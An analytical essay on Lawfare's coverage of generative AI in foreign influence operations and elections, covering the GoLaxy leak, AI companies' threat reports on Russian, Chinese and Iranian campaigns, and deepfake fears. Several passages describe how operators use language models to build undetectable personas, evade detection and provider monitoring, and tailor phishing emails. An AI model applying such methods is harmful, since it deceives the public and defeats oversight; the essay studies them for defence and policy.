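# Lawfare on generative AI in foreign influence operations and elections

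## Lawfare's coverage and its two views of AI propaganda

Lawfare is a non-profit US publication on national security law and policy. Benjamin Wittes, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith started it in September 2010 as a three-person blog, mostly about the law of counterterrorism. It now has a staff, several podcasts and a much wider range of subjects. In *Fifteen Years of Lawfare*, Wittes (2025) included technology policy among the expansions he had never imagined. The Lawfare Institute publishes the site, and articles as recent as September 2025 also credit the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as a partner. Its writers include staff editors, academics, practicing lawyers, journalists and current and former officials, and they disagree about AI propaganda. In the fall of 2025, Lawfare ran a podcast episode with a prominent skeptic about deepfakes and, five weeks later, one about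 a Chinese company that appeared to be building an AI propaganda system.

Lawfare covers the subject in ordinary articles and in three audio series. Lawfare Daily is its general podcast. Arbiters of Truth is a special series on disinformation and online speech that Lawfare launched before the 2020 US election (Lawfare, 2019), and it included both alarmed and skeptical views from early on. In *Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron on Deep Fakes* (Patja, Chesney and Citron, 2020), two law professors set out the dangers of deepfakes. In Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, the reporter Joe Bernstein argued that anxiety over bad information drew more attention and money than the problem merited. The newest series is Scaling Laws, which *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025) introduced as a podcast on AI law and policy that Lawfare makes with the University of Texas School of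 Law. Some of its episodes also run on Lawfare Daily.

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. This definition closely follows the one in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Josh Goldstein, DiResta and colleagues, 2023), and it applies whoever is behind the message and whether or not the message is true. For example, someone who spreads accurate news through fake American identities is running an influence operation. The aim may be to persuade people, to stir up those who already agree, or to distract from an awkward story by crowding it out with other content. Operators usually post through fake online identities, called personas.

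A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears real. Chesney and Citron (2018) introduced the term to Lawfare's readers in February 2018 in *Deepfakes*, which listed scenarios such as the release of a fake recording of a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election. They also saw a less obvious danger, that people who know convincing fakes exist have a ready excuse to disbelieve real evidence they dislike. Chesney and Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in a law review article, *Deep Fakes*, which they drafted that July.

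Chesney, Citron and Farid (2020) brought the name to Lawfare in *All's Clear for Deepfakes*. Their example is the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which Donald Trump boasted of grabbing women. When the tape came out in 2016, Trump struggled to defend his words, but a year later he suggested that the recording was fake or manipulated. He could make that denial without any deepfake existing, as long as his audience had heard that such fakes were possible.

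### The case for worry

Most AI propaganda is text posted by personas, not deepfakes. Renée DiResta thinks such text will matter more in the long run than fabricated video because it changes how people deal with one another. DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University and a Lawfare contributing editor, spent years at the Stanford Internet Observatory tracking foreign influence operations. She explained her reasoning in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a Scaling Laws episode of October 31, 2025.

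She starts with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 election. People in their twenties ran the accounts that mattered from an office in St. Petersburg, while the automated "Russian bots" were less sophisticated. The operators were assigned specific personas: a Black woman of a certain age, a young right-winger, an old right-winger, a liberal woman. They wrote in the first person and got slang wrong, particularly when they pretended to be Black Americans. To avoid writing bad English, they copied other people's text, and investigators could find the originals. The fake young conservatives took memes from the activist group Turning Point USA and put their own logos on top. Profile pictures also gave personas away, because the operators had often stolen them from strangers' Instagram accounts.

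Generative AI removes each of these signs. A language model can learn a community's idiom if an operator fine-tunes it on that community's posts. It writes new sentences each time, so operators don't have to plagiarize. Image generators can create the face of a person who doesn't exist. Early generated faces had visible flaws, but an operator can now show the same invented person in many poses, on vacation, and with invented children. A language model can also hold a conversation as that person, which used to take a paid employee.

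For a while, error messages were a new sign that an account was using a language model. A reply account would trigger a safety rule and post the resulting message, which said something like a large language model could not do what it had been asked. Then people started posting the phrase as a joke, and it became nearly useless for finding bots. DiResta's argument is strongest on concealment, because every step rests on something investigators used to catch Russian accounts, but an account that escapes detection may still fail to persuade anyone.

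DiResta and her colleagues had seen much of this coming. She had early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and remembers judging that its long-form propaganda did not need to be perfect, only good enough. The 2023 report with Josh Goldstein grew out of a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford group and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which brought 30 experts together for a workshop in October 2021. Josh Goldstein and colleagues sorted the likely changes under three heads:

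- **Actors.** Cheaper text makes propaganda attractive to more groups, and firms that sell it for hire gain an edge if they automate.
- **Behavior.** Operations become easier to scale. Expensive tactics such as personal messages get cheap, and new ones appear, such as a chatbot that argues with one target at a time.
- **Content.** Messages improve when the propagandist does not know the target's language or culture well, and they become harder to trace because no two need be alike.

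They were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confident about how. They could not foresee, for example, whether operators would invest in their own models, whether a model built for persuasion would outperform a general one, or when easy-to-use tools would reach the public. ChatGPT had settled the last question when it was released a few weeks before the report came out. They also said they wanted to avoid inflating the threat, and noted that several of them worked for AI developers.

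They wrote in their report that a propagandist needs four things to run an operation with a language model: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience the output can influence. This list is directly relevant to the later dispute because cheap AI supplies the first two and helps with the others only indirectly, if at all.

### GoLaxy

The case that made the worry concrete began when a trusted researcher sent a link to Brett Goldstein, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service who now works at Vanderbilt University (and is not the Josh Goldstein of the 2023 report). The link led to a set of PDFs in Mandarin, which Goldstein does not read. He did not want to put them into a commercial chatbot, so he stayed up installing a language model on an isolated machine and used it to translate them in chunks. He saw system diagrams, grids of faces, and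 then photographs of members of Congress. He took the files to his colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin. Benson at first suspected that they were not worth much time.

The two researchers concluded that a disgruntled employee had leaked the files from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Some were presentations for possible clients. One was a strategy paper that described information warfare against targets including Taiwan and the United States, and defended it by saying that the Americans do the same. The size of the leak is uncertain. Alan Rozenshtein, the host of *The GoLaxy Revelations*, relied on press coverage and described a 399-page document, while Benson, who had read the material, said it was 299 pages, or roughly 450 in English. The transcript is machine-made and may contain an error in one of the figures.

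GoLaxy called its product a "Smart Propaganda System". As Goldstein explained it, the system gathers millions of data points a day from its targets' social media and uses them to build psychological profiles. From these profiles, it works out which message will produce a given result with a given target. It also maintains what the company called resilient personas, accounts that can put out messages without getting caught. The files repeatedly discussed how to avoid losing accounts, which Goldstein thought revealed the company's intent.

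Goldstein and Benson were more careful about generative AI than much of the commentary on the case. The older parts of the system ran on conventional neural networks. On GoLaxy's website, they found partnerships with Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, and DeepSeek, the AI laboratory, and extrapolated that the company was moving to generative models. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, which covered the leak in August 2025, went further and reported that GoLaxy had used DeepSeek's reasoning model to create personas. One of GoLaxy's two claimed operations took place in Hong Kong in 2020, before such tools were available, so any success it had cannot be credited to them.

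Benson said that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research body directly under China's cabinet, had clearly set up GoLaxy. The company's clients included Chinese intelligence agencies, and it described itself as serving national security. Benson added that, while reading, he had found it hard to tell whether GoLaxy was overstating its connections. According to Axios, the company allegedly used personas in Hong Kong to rebut opposition to the 2020 national security law. It also worked on Taiwan's 2024 election, where Benson understood that its purpose was to push one story line against the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist, rather than to sow confusion.

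The evidence about the United States is thinner. Axios reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders, which shows interest and perhaps preparation. Goldstein conceded that it was unclear what GoLaxy collected on them, but given how easy collection has become, he saw no reason the company would not do in the United States what it had done elsewhere. GoLaxy denied the claims. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not public at the time, though Goldstein said in October that he and Benson had since released them.

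An experiment that Goldstein and his colleagues had run more than a year earlier frightened him as much as the leak. They took a person's details from LinkedIn and had a language model write a tailored email inviting that person to present a paper somewhere far away. An AI-generated voice then phoned to follow up. Most academics archive such invitations unread, but between 70 and 80% of the tailored messages got a click. Goldstein said the technical work took about five minutes.

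Clicking a link does not show that someone believed anything new or would vote differently. Goldstein did not say how many recipients there were or how an ordinary invitation, with or without the phone call, would have fared, so we don't know how much the AI tailoring contributed. The bait also appealed to professional vanity rather than political opinion. DiResta compared the result to spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to one chosen victim, and that comparison seems right. The experiment is alarming evidence that AI can help an intelligence service target an official or a researcher. It is weak evidence about whether AI can sway an electorate, partly because the email went straight to its recipient and nobody had to find an audience.

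### The doubts in the same conversation

When Rozenshtein raised the victory of the DPP's candidate in Taiwan with his guests, Benson replied that nobody knows what would have happened without the campaign, and that the party might have won by more. Taiwan is also a hard target because most people there know that China aims propaganda at them. The only evidence of success in Hong Kong is the company's own claim. Benson said researchers would have to learn to detect the personas, then count them, and then design an experiment to compare people the personas reached with people they didn't. He said most of the evidence for now is anecdotal.

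DiResta was the most useful skeptic in the discussion, although she also proposed the mechanism of concealment. She and Josh Goldstein had been studying how contractors boast in leaked documents. One contractor for the Russian government bragged that only 1% of its accounts were ever found and that it was turning opinion against Ukrainian officials by making them look corrupt. Stories of that kind did circulate, but nobody could say whether they came from the contractor. Chinese contractors tended to brag about how many messages they had posted or tasks they had completed, which satisfies a boss but doesn't show any effect on readers. When her team at Stanford examined Chinese networks that posted about the Uyghurs, most of the accounts had never received a reply.

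The Internet Research Agency had done far better with people and stolen memes. Some of its accounts gained several hundred thousand followers, prominent people amplified them, and journalists embedded their posts in news articles. DiResta attributes this mainly to the almost three years from 2015 when no platform was looking for the Russians, and little to the quality of the writing. Platforms began looking for such accounts in late 2017, and she had not seen comparable success since. She could not recall any viral moment that could be attributed to a Chinese network. In GoLaxy's own files, she read an admission that China was well behind Russia at getting a real response from an audience.

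In the Tenet Media case, US prosecutors alleged that Russian money had gone through an American company to right-wing influencers. DiResta thinks that using an authentic voice with an existing audience saves the trouble of building a persona. Paying influencers is expensive, however, compared with using AI, which can generate unlimited text for almost nothing.

### Wilde and the institutions

Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia and election security at the National Security Council in 2018 and 2019, focuses on how propaganda affects its audience. In *From Panic to Policy*, Wilde (2024) pointed out that scholars have argued for a century about what media does to people and still have no consensus on whether foreign propaganda works. He cited a study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign in which Gregory Eady and colleagues found no significant link between seeing the posts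 and later changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. If that campaign, the most successful operation in DiResta's account, did not change its readers' opinions, a Chinese network without readers is unlikely to do better.

The evidence is mixed, as Wilde acknowledged. He also cited an earlier study that linked the Russian accounts' activity to changes in the 2016 polls, and historical research in which covertly spreading scandal about a candidate may have affected election results. Eady and colleagues studied only one platform and a human-written campaign.

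Wilde went further and inferred from this confusion that if researchers cannot work out how media changes minds, foreign governments probably cannot either. This does not fully follow, because an advertiser can learn that one headline outsells another without knowing why, and an operator with a language model can try thousands of headlines. But trial and error requires a measure of success, and an operator abroad mostly sees likes, replies and clicks, which leaves them in the same position as Brett Goldstein with his invitations.

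Wilde's history suggests that the idea behind GoLaxy's sales pitch is old. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Lippmann and other writers who had helped build American support for the First World War believed the public was easily led. Scholars later mocked this as the "magic bullet" model, and by the television age they had largely abandoned the idea that a message affects everyone who receives it in the same way. Personal data revived the model. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that harvested data from millions of Facebook users, rested on the assumption that anyone with enough data about people can steer them. GoLaxy's psychological profiles rest on the same assumption, and Benson said he had not had the chance to vet the models behind them. Wilde noted that the science is unsettled even for digital advertising, an industry with more data than any propagandist.

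Fears about deepfakes concern evidence more than persuasion. The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that recordings act as a backstop for testimony because people speak more truthfully when a tape might contradict them, and that realistic fakes would remove that check. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* replies that this discussion has neglected a long tradition of faked photographs. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepted that fakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from real recordings, but called for "institutional, rather than digital, backstops". He presented the argument to Lawfare's audience in Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, a conversation that ranged from earlier audiovisual media to what did and did not happen in the 2024 elections.

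Courts are the best example. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) argues that even undetectable fakes pose the same challenge for judges as earlier kinds of evidence that people could falsify. However real a recording looks, someone has to vouch to the court for where it came from, and the other side can question that person. Courts handle forged letters the same way, and the procedure still works when the forgeries improve.

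Voters have no procedure like a court's for testing a recording, which gives the worried side its best answer. A court can take months to examine a recording that a voter hears once, the night before the polls open. Chesney and colleagues observed that social media posts circulate for only hours, so a correction arrives after most of the harm. Wilde's position also depends on people trusting the institutions that are supposed to vouch for what is real, and he made trust the main task. He pointed to a survey in 22 democracies in which trust in institutions depended on fair access to policymaking, whether officials respond to citizens, and how corrupt government seems. These problems have little to do with detecting fakes and would take a long time to fix.

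Wilde does think propaganda can do harm. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he, Thomas Rid, Olga Belogolova and Lee Foster argued that playing down the risk and exaggerating it both help foreign propagandists. Three of them discussed the essay in Tech Policy Press' *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*. Wilde's concern about exaggeration is surprisingly close to one that Chesney and Citron raised. He fears that alarm about manipulation weakens faith in democracy, and they warned in 2020 that growing awareness of deepfakes itself helps liars. Every warning about fakes, including theirs, therefore adds a little to the liar's dividend.

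### Production, distribution and the missing successes

Much of the disagreement is about which part of an influence operation is hard. If the hard part is producing content, AI changes a great deal, because it makes fluent, tailored text almost free. If it is distribution, or getting content in front of real people, AI mostly adds more text that nobody reads. DiResta remarked that she too could run a bot that pushes out 200,000 messages in an hour. The unanswered Uyghur posts, the money for influencers, and Wilde's complaint that people confuse the volume of foreign activity with its consequences all suggest that distribution is the harder part.

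Combining two of DiResta's points gives a good reply, though. The Internet Research Agency built its following because its accounts survived for years. If AI removes the signs investigators use to find accounts, more of them will survive, and some may have time to build an audience by talking to people. Better production would then slowly widen distribution. GoLaxy's resilient personas were meant to do this. An AI-run persona with a large following of real people would be evidence for this argument, but neither Goldstein nor Benson gave an example of one.

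They would say that nobody should expect to see one, because an operation that works stays hidden and the ones that come to light may be the clumsy ones. The other disagreement is over what the shortage of known successes means. Companies such as OpenAI still publish reports on the campaigns they stop, but DiResta complained that the research groups and platform teams that once did much of the work of finding them have closed or shrunk. Benson did not even know whether the number of personas was large or small.

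Wilde objects to assuming that propaganda is "necessarily successful, merely understudied", because no lack of evidence could count against that belief. He is right that the burden of proof is on those who claim an effect. But studies like Eady's need someone to identify the accounts first, and Twitter, now X, used to release whole datasets that made this possible. A hidden campaign with a mass following would probably leave something to notice, if only a popular account with no person behind it, but a campaign aimed at selected politicians and thought leaders, like those profiled in GoLaxy's files, might not.

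## What AI companies' threat reports show about Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns

Even when investigators find a network of fake accounts, they may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. In *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, published by Lawfare in June 2023, Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described five ways to tell whether a propaganda campaign was using a language model. They were writing eight months before OpenAI began reporting publicly on the misuse of its models, and they expected all five methods to miss a good deal.

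### Five ways to find out

An investigator who finds thousands of fake accounts supporting a candidate, and can show that a language model wrote their posts, has very good evidence. The simplest way to identify AI text is by reading it, but people are bad at telling it from human writing. The best clue in 2023 was the error message that DiResta described, which operators posted by accident. That April, an anonymous researcher found thousands of Twitter accounts that had posted the same apology for being unable to generate offensive content. Goldstein and Lohn expected operators to start filtering out these messages, and suspected that anyone still posting them ran a low-quality campaign. Operators were still making the mistake in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI found refusals on their social media accounts and websites. People copying the messages as a joke did more than filtering to make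 the clue unreliable.

A language model chooses each word from a list of likely next words, and over a long enough text these choices leave a statistical pattern that software can look for, even when people miss it. Detectors based on this pattern have helped expose content farms, but they have also led to false accusations against students. An AI company can make its text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that readers don't notice but the company can test for. It could also give each suspicious user a different watermark, which would show which account had produced a text. But editing weakens a watermark, and watermarking can't identify text from models that don't use it.

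Journalists and researchers can also interview propagandists or infiltrate their organizations. In 2015 Lyudmila Savchuk went undercover at the Internet Research Agency, and a Russian reporter later did the same at another troll farm, Cyber Front Z. Interviews can show that a group is *not* using AI, because an employee's account of how the work is done is better evidence of that than an analyst's failure to spot machine-written posts. Josh Goldstein and Lohn warned that firms selling propaganda may claim to use AI to look modern, and that infiltrators in authoritarian countries risk their safety. They also mentioned leaks, of which the GoLaxy files are a later example.

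In 2024 an anonymous source gave German and Estonian media about 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor that helped to run the Doppelganger campaign. The campaign copied the websites of newspapers such as *The Washington Post*, put one false story on each copy, and tried to draw readers there with social media comments. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed them on a Lawfare podcast, Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*. He found only one instruction to use AI, a June 2023 memo that told staff to redo memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin or Kandinsky. The irregular gaps between posting a comment and taking a screenshot of it also suggested that people were doing the work. Rid wondered why the US Justice Department had emphasized AI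 so heavily when it announced its case against the campaign.

OpenAI found more use of AI in Doppelganger than the leaked files show. By May 2024, the company had identified people acting for the campaign who used its models to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, produce headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts. Perhaps the agency's staff seldom wrote about their use of AI, or perhaps another contractor did that part of the work.

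Intelligence agencies can break into an operator's systems and watch the operator work. Changing AI providers does not protect an operator from this, and the agency may learn that a campaign uses no AI. But US agencies face strict limits when a campaign is domestic, and they do not disclose everything they find. They disclosed one case in July 2024, when the Justice Department seized two web domains and searched 968 social media accounts that it linked to a Russian "bot farm". According to the department, an editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organized the development of the farm, which used AI to create personas. The action gave the public specific accounts and a named sponsor, which text analysis alone could not have provided.

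The last approach is for AI companies to monitor their own users. A company can flag an account that produces many political messages in a short time. It can also search its records for text posted by a network that a social media platform has removed. Goldstein and Lohn noted that this approach depends on what records the company keeps and whether it is willing to publish what it finds. They thought it might catch only a small share of campaigns in the long run, because operators would move to models that nobody monitors. For now, the findings that companies publish have become a main public source on how propagandists use AI.

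### What the companies have reported

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five operations that the company had stopped over three months. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth. The operations used AI to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for accounts, translate, and fix code. All five mixed AI text with older material, such as handwritten posts and copied memes. Some used the models to reply to their own posts, which made the accounts look popular, but none attracted many real readers. A week later, Lawfare discussed the findings with one of OpenAI's lawyers in *OpenAI’s Shutdown of State-Backed Information Operations with Alex Iftimie* (Anderson, Iftimie and Patja, 2024).

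OpenAI's count of networks passed 20 in October 2024 and 40 a year later, but it includes more than propaganda, so it does not measure how much propaganda grew. The news outlet SAN (2024) described the first 20 as attempts to influence elections, although OpenAI's report also covered cyber operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted the 40 networks from February 2024 onward and included scammers and hackers. Its account of how operators work is more useful than its count. Operators were adding AI to their existing routines, and more of them were using several companies' models. One group that OpenAI caught in 2024 was found using Anthropic's models in 2025, and the two companies connected the cases only because both had published details.

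Google issued a similar report on its Gemini models in January 2025. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operators that Google identified. The operators used Gemini for research, translation, and drafting messages and personas. Google concluded that the model let them work faster and produce more but did not give them fundamentally new abilities.

OpenAI's reports repeatedly describe operators using ChatGPT for office work. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write posts and then to write performance reviews about those posts for their bosses. Such requests have helped investigators a great deal, because an operator who asks a chatbot to polish a progress report reveals to the company that runs it what the whole team is doing.

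### Russia: the International Burke Institute

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a campaign built around a website, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site's articles. They also used it to reply to real people on Substack, write German-language posts for a Telegram channel that criticized Ukraine, and design logos for a dozen channels. They asked ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian.

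OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the site. When the company checked 36 of them, it found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author, such as an Australian professor of food science for an article on migration. The site also published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. One article called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", an obvious slip by someone translating from a Slavic language, in which *svetofor* means traffic light. DiResta's argument that AI removes the old signs of a foreign operation holds only where operators use it well, and these operators were still plagiarizing and mistranslating in 2026.

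OpenAI put IBI at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure that Ben Nimmo, now a principal investigator at OpenAI, devised in 2020. An operation in Category One stays on one platform and never spreads beyond its own accounts. Category Two mostly covers operations that post on several platforms but fail to reach real communities. In Category Three, content appears on several platforms and some real users pick it up. An operation reaches Category Four when media outside the social platforms carry its message, Category Five when celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and Category Six when it provokes a policy response or violence.

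IBI's posts generally had few views, but its Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, which helps explain why it was rated above Two. The scale measures how widely a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. A rating can also be based on little evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a Russian operation called Stop News a Three, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organizations. When OpenAI (2025) checked again, the operation's main X account had 172 followers and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

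### China: data centers and tariffs

The Chinese operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report targeted the American debate about AI. One group of users asked ChatGPT for English comments and cartoons claiming that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake posted them with links to real news stories. According to OpenAI, the users probably worked on a social media team at a private company with provincial government clients in China. The users also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a YouTuber to criticize American life. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a well-known dissident, but it refused to write personal attacks on him.

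People on the team set the strategy and used AI for much of the routine writing and some of the programming. In its own reports, the team described building believable personas that could last, which was also the aim of GoLaxy's system. A second group attacked US tariffs and technology policy, but most of its posts got little or no response, and OpenAI rated it Category One. Related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. They had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help.

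### Iran: the invented journalists

The Iranian operation in the May 2024 report, the International Union of Virtual Media, used OpenAI's models to write and translate articles for its own website. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a later Iranian operation, which it calls "Bogus Bylines" and which found a better way to reach readers.

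Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare the pitches and draft internal reports. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Most were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the work resembled that of a company running a campaign for hire, and rated it Category Four.

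The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, which they posted on social media. The comments got few likes, views or replies. The articles also prompted little discussion, so their reach depended on readers the outlets already had.

### Distribution as the obstacle

Nimmo has argued since the first report that getting propaganda in front of people is harder than producing it. In remarks carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said AI gives an operator more text and better translations, but without a credible way to deliver them, "you're going to struggle getting it across". He later told EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, that the use of AI was "evolution rather than revolution".

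The best support for this comes from comparisons within a single campaign, because the operators and the model stay the same. In the Iranian case, articles that editors accepted had a ready-made audience, while the comments had almost none. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, gave a closer comparison from a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Some of its AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the main reason was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The posts also differed in wording, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the gap would be hard to explain if AI text were enough to win an audience.

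Alongside Bogus Bylines, OpenAI disclosed a Russian operation that it called "Dark Clark" and rated Category Five. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, these two cases were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact, and few of its earlier cases had been rated above Category One or Two. Dark Clark operated in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

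AI played a limited part. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to a superior, though it also helped them produce forged documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also appear to have controlled a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The center's Latin American employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what it published. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI.

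Dark Clark therefore supports Nimmo's view of what makes a campaign spread, but it weakens the reassuring idea that campaigns using AI don't spread. Its success is easy to overstate, because an official denial shows that a rumor got the government's attention, not that many people believed it, and some of the evidence comes from operators reporting their achievements to a boss. The Social Design Agency's staff did the same, and Rid found their claims so careless that he would not accept them as proof. But the evidence for Dark Clark also includes public denials and fact-checks, which the operators did not write. In 2024, Nimmo had warned Bond, a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

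### The campaigns nobody caught

Goldstein and Lohn warned in 2023 that easily caught campaigns may be unlike the rest, and this applies to all of these reports. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Through these requests, OpenAI learned of a much larger effort, which the status reports described as having at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

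This limits what anyone can conclude from the low ratings. Operators who use ChatGPT from countries where OpenAI forbids access may be less careful than those who run their own models, and perhaps worse at finding an audience. In June 2026 OpenAI could not explain why two Chinese groups had used an American model when Chinese ones were available. The problem weakens the claim that AI propaganda usually fails, which depends on which campaigns come to light, much more than it weakens Nimmo's argument about distribution. His argument also rests on comparisons between posts by the same people. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that the Russian case shed light on campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. So a campaign can have real effects before anyone publicly connects it to its sponsor.

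The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI did not name the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, so outsiders cannot easily check how many people read them. OpenAI had an interest in the subject of its June 2026 report, which linked complaints about data centers to China. The company needs more data centers, and the related accounts had targeted it. The report could make sincere critics easier to dismiss, although OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and found no sign that they had changed opinion.

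Publicity can also help the propagandists. The Social Design Agency kept a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports about its work, and it opened a promotional video for the Kremlin by mentioning that it had been exposed. Rid told Jurecic and colleagues that anxious Western coverage had given Doppelganger its biggest boost. He still wanted investigators to expose campaigns, but thought they should report minor ones only to specialists. He also thought that taking away an operator's websites and accounts did more good than issuing warnings.

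### Who is still looking

DiResta's complaint that research groups and platform teams have closed or shrunk matters more if AI companies see only part of the problem. The US government has cut back too. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and that April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Some of the work continued in 2026. X removed accounts in the Chinese network on its own, and OpenAI traced the whole IBI operation from a few social media posts. But AI companies cannot fully replace the lost investigators. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how text from its models is distributed, and it has no records of what people write with another company's model.

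Sharing data would help with both problems. After OpenAI's first report, Josh Goldstein and DiResta argued that such reports should become standard across the industry and that companies should share data alongside them. Like Wilde and his co-authors, they thought both exaggerating the threat and ignoring it were harmful. Facebook once gave selected researchers material similar to Twitter's old datasets. With such data, an AI company can search its records for matching text, and outside researchers can look for accounts the company missed and run more studies like Eady's.

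## Deepfakes in the 2024 elections: what was feared and what was observed

Most of the campaigns that AI companies have stopped were trying to influence opinion in general. The main fear about elections was that someone would release a convincing fake of a candidate too late for anyone to rebut it before the vote. Chesney and Citron outlined that scenario for Lawfare in 2018. It seemed much closer after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and other companies followed with tools that anyone could use. Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 or 2024.

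*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, collects some of the predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In surveys it cites, 84% of respondents in eight countries were concerned about fake content made with AI, and 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

A year before the US vote, Jurecic, Lostri and colleagues (2023) asked in Lawfare's *Will Generative AI Reshape Elections?* which concerns were overstated and which deserved closer attention. The guests, Matt Perault and Scott Babwah Brennen, had just published a report on generative AI in political advertising, so the conversation was about what campaigns might do with AI. That subject drew less alarm at the time than foreign deepfakes but became much more important in 2026.

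A week before Election Day 2024, Lawfare interviewed Cait Conley, a senior adviser at CISA, the federal agency that helps states secure their elections (Jurecic, Lostri and colleagues, 2024, *How CISA Is Working to Protect the Election*). Conley said that generative AI had not brought "any fundamentally new risks" to the election but had made existing ones worse. She said it helped foreign operators produce personas and text, and lowered the skill a hacker needed. CISA had warned that someone might use deepfakes to harass or discredit election officials, but Conley had not seen that happen. When Lostri asked whether the AI-assisted operations were reaching people who could be swayed, Conley described how operators used the tools but gave no measure of their effect. Part of her job was to maintain public confidence in the vote, which is a reason to treat her account as good evidence of what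 CISA saw but weaker evidence of how much it mattered.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The incident closest to the feared scenario occurred on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to stay home and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. His client was Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer said he had acted without Phillips's knowledge.

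The state's attorney general quickly told voters to ignore the message, and the secretary of state's office repeated the warning on every outlet it could reach. Conley said that turnout was higher than the secretary of state had projected. This makes a large effect on turnout unlikely, though a projection is only an estimate and some voters may still have stayed home. Officials had two days to respond. Responding would have been much harder if the calls had gone out on the morning of the vote.

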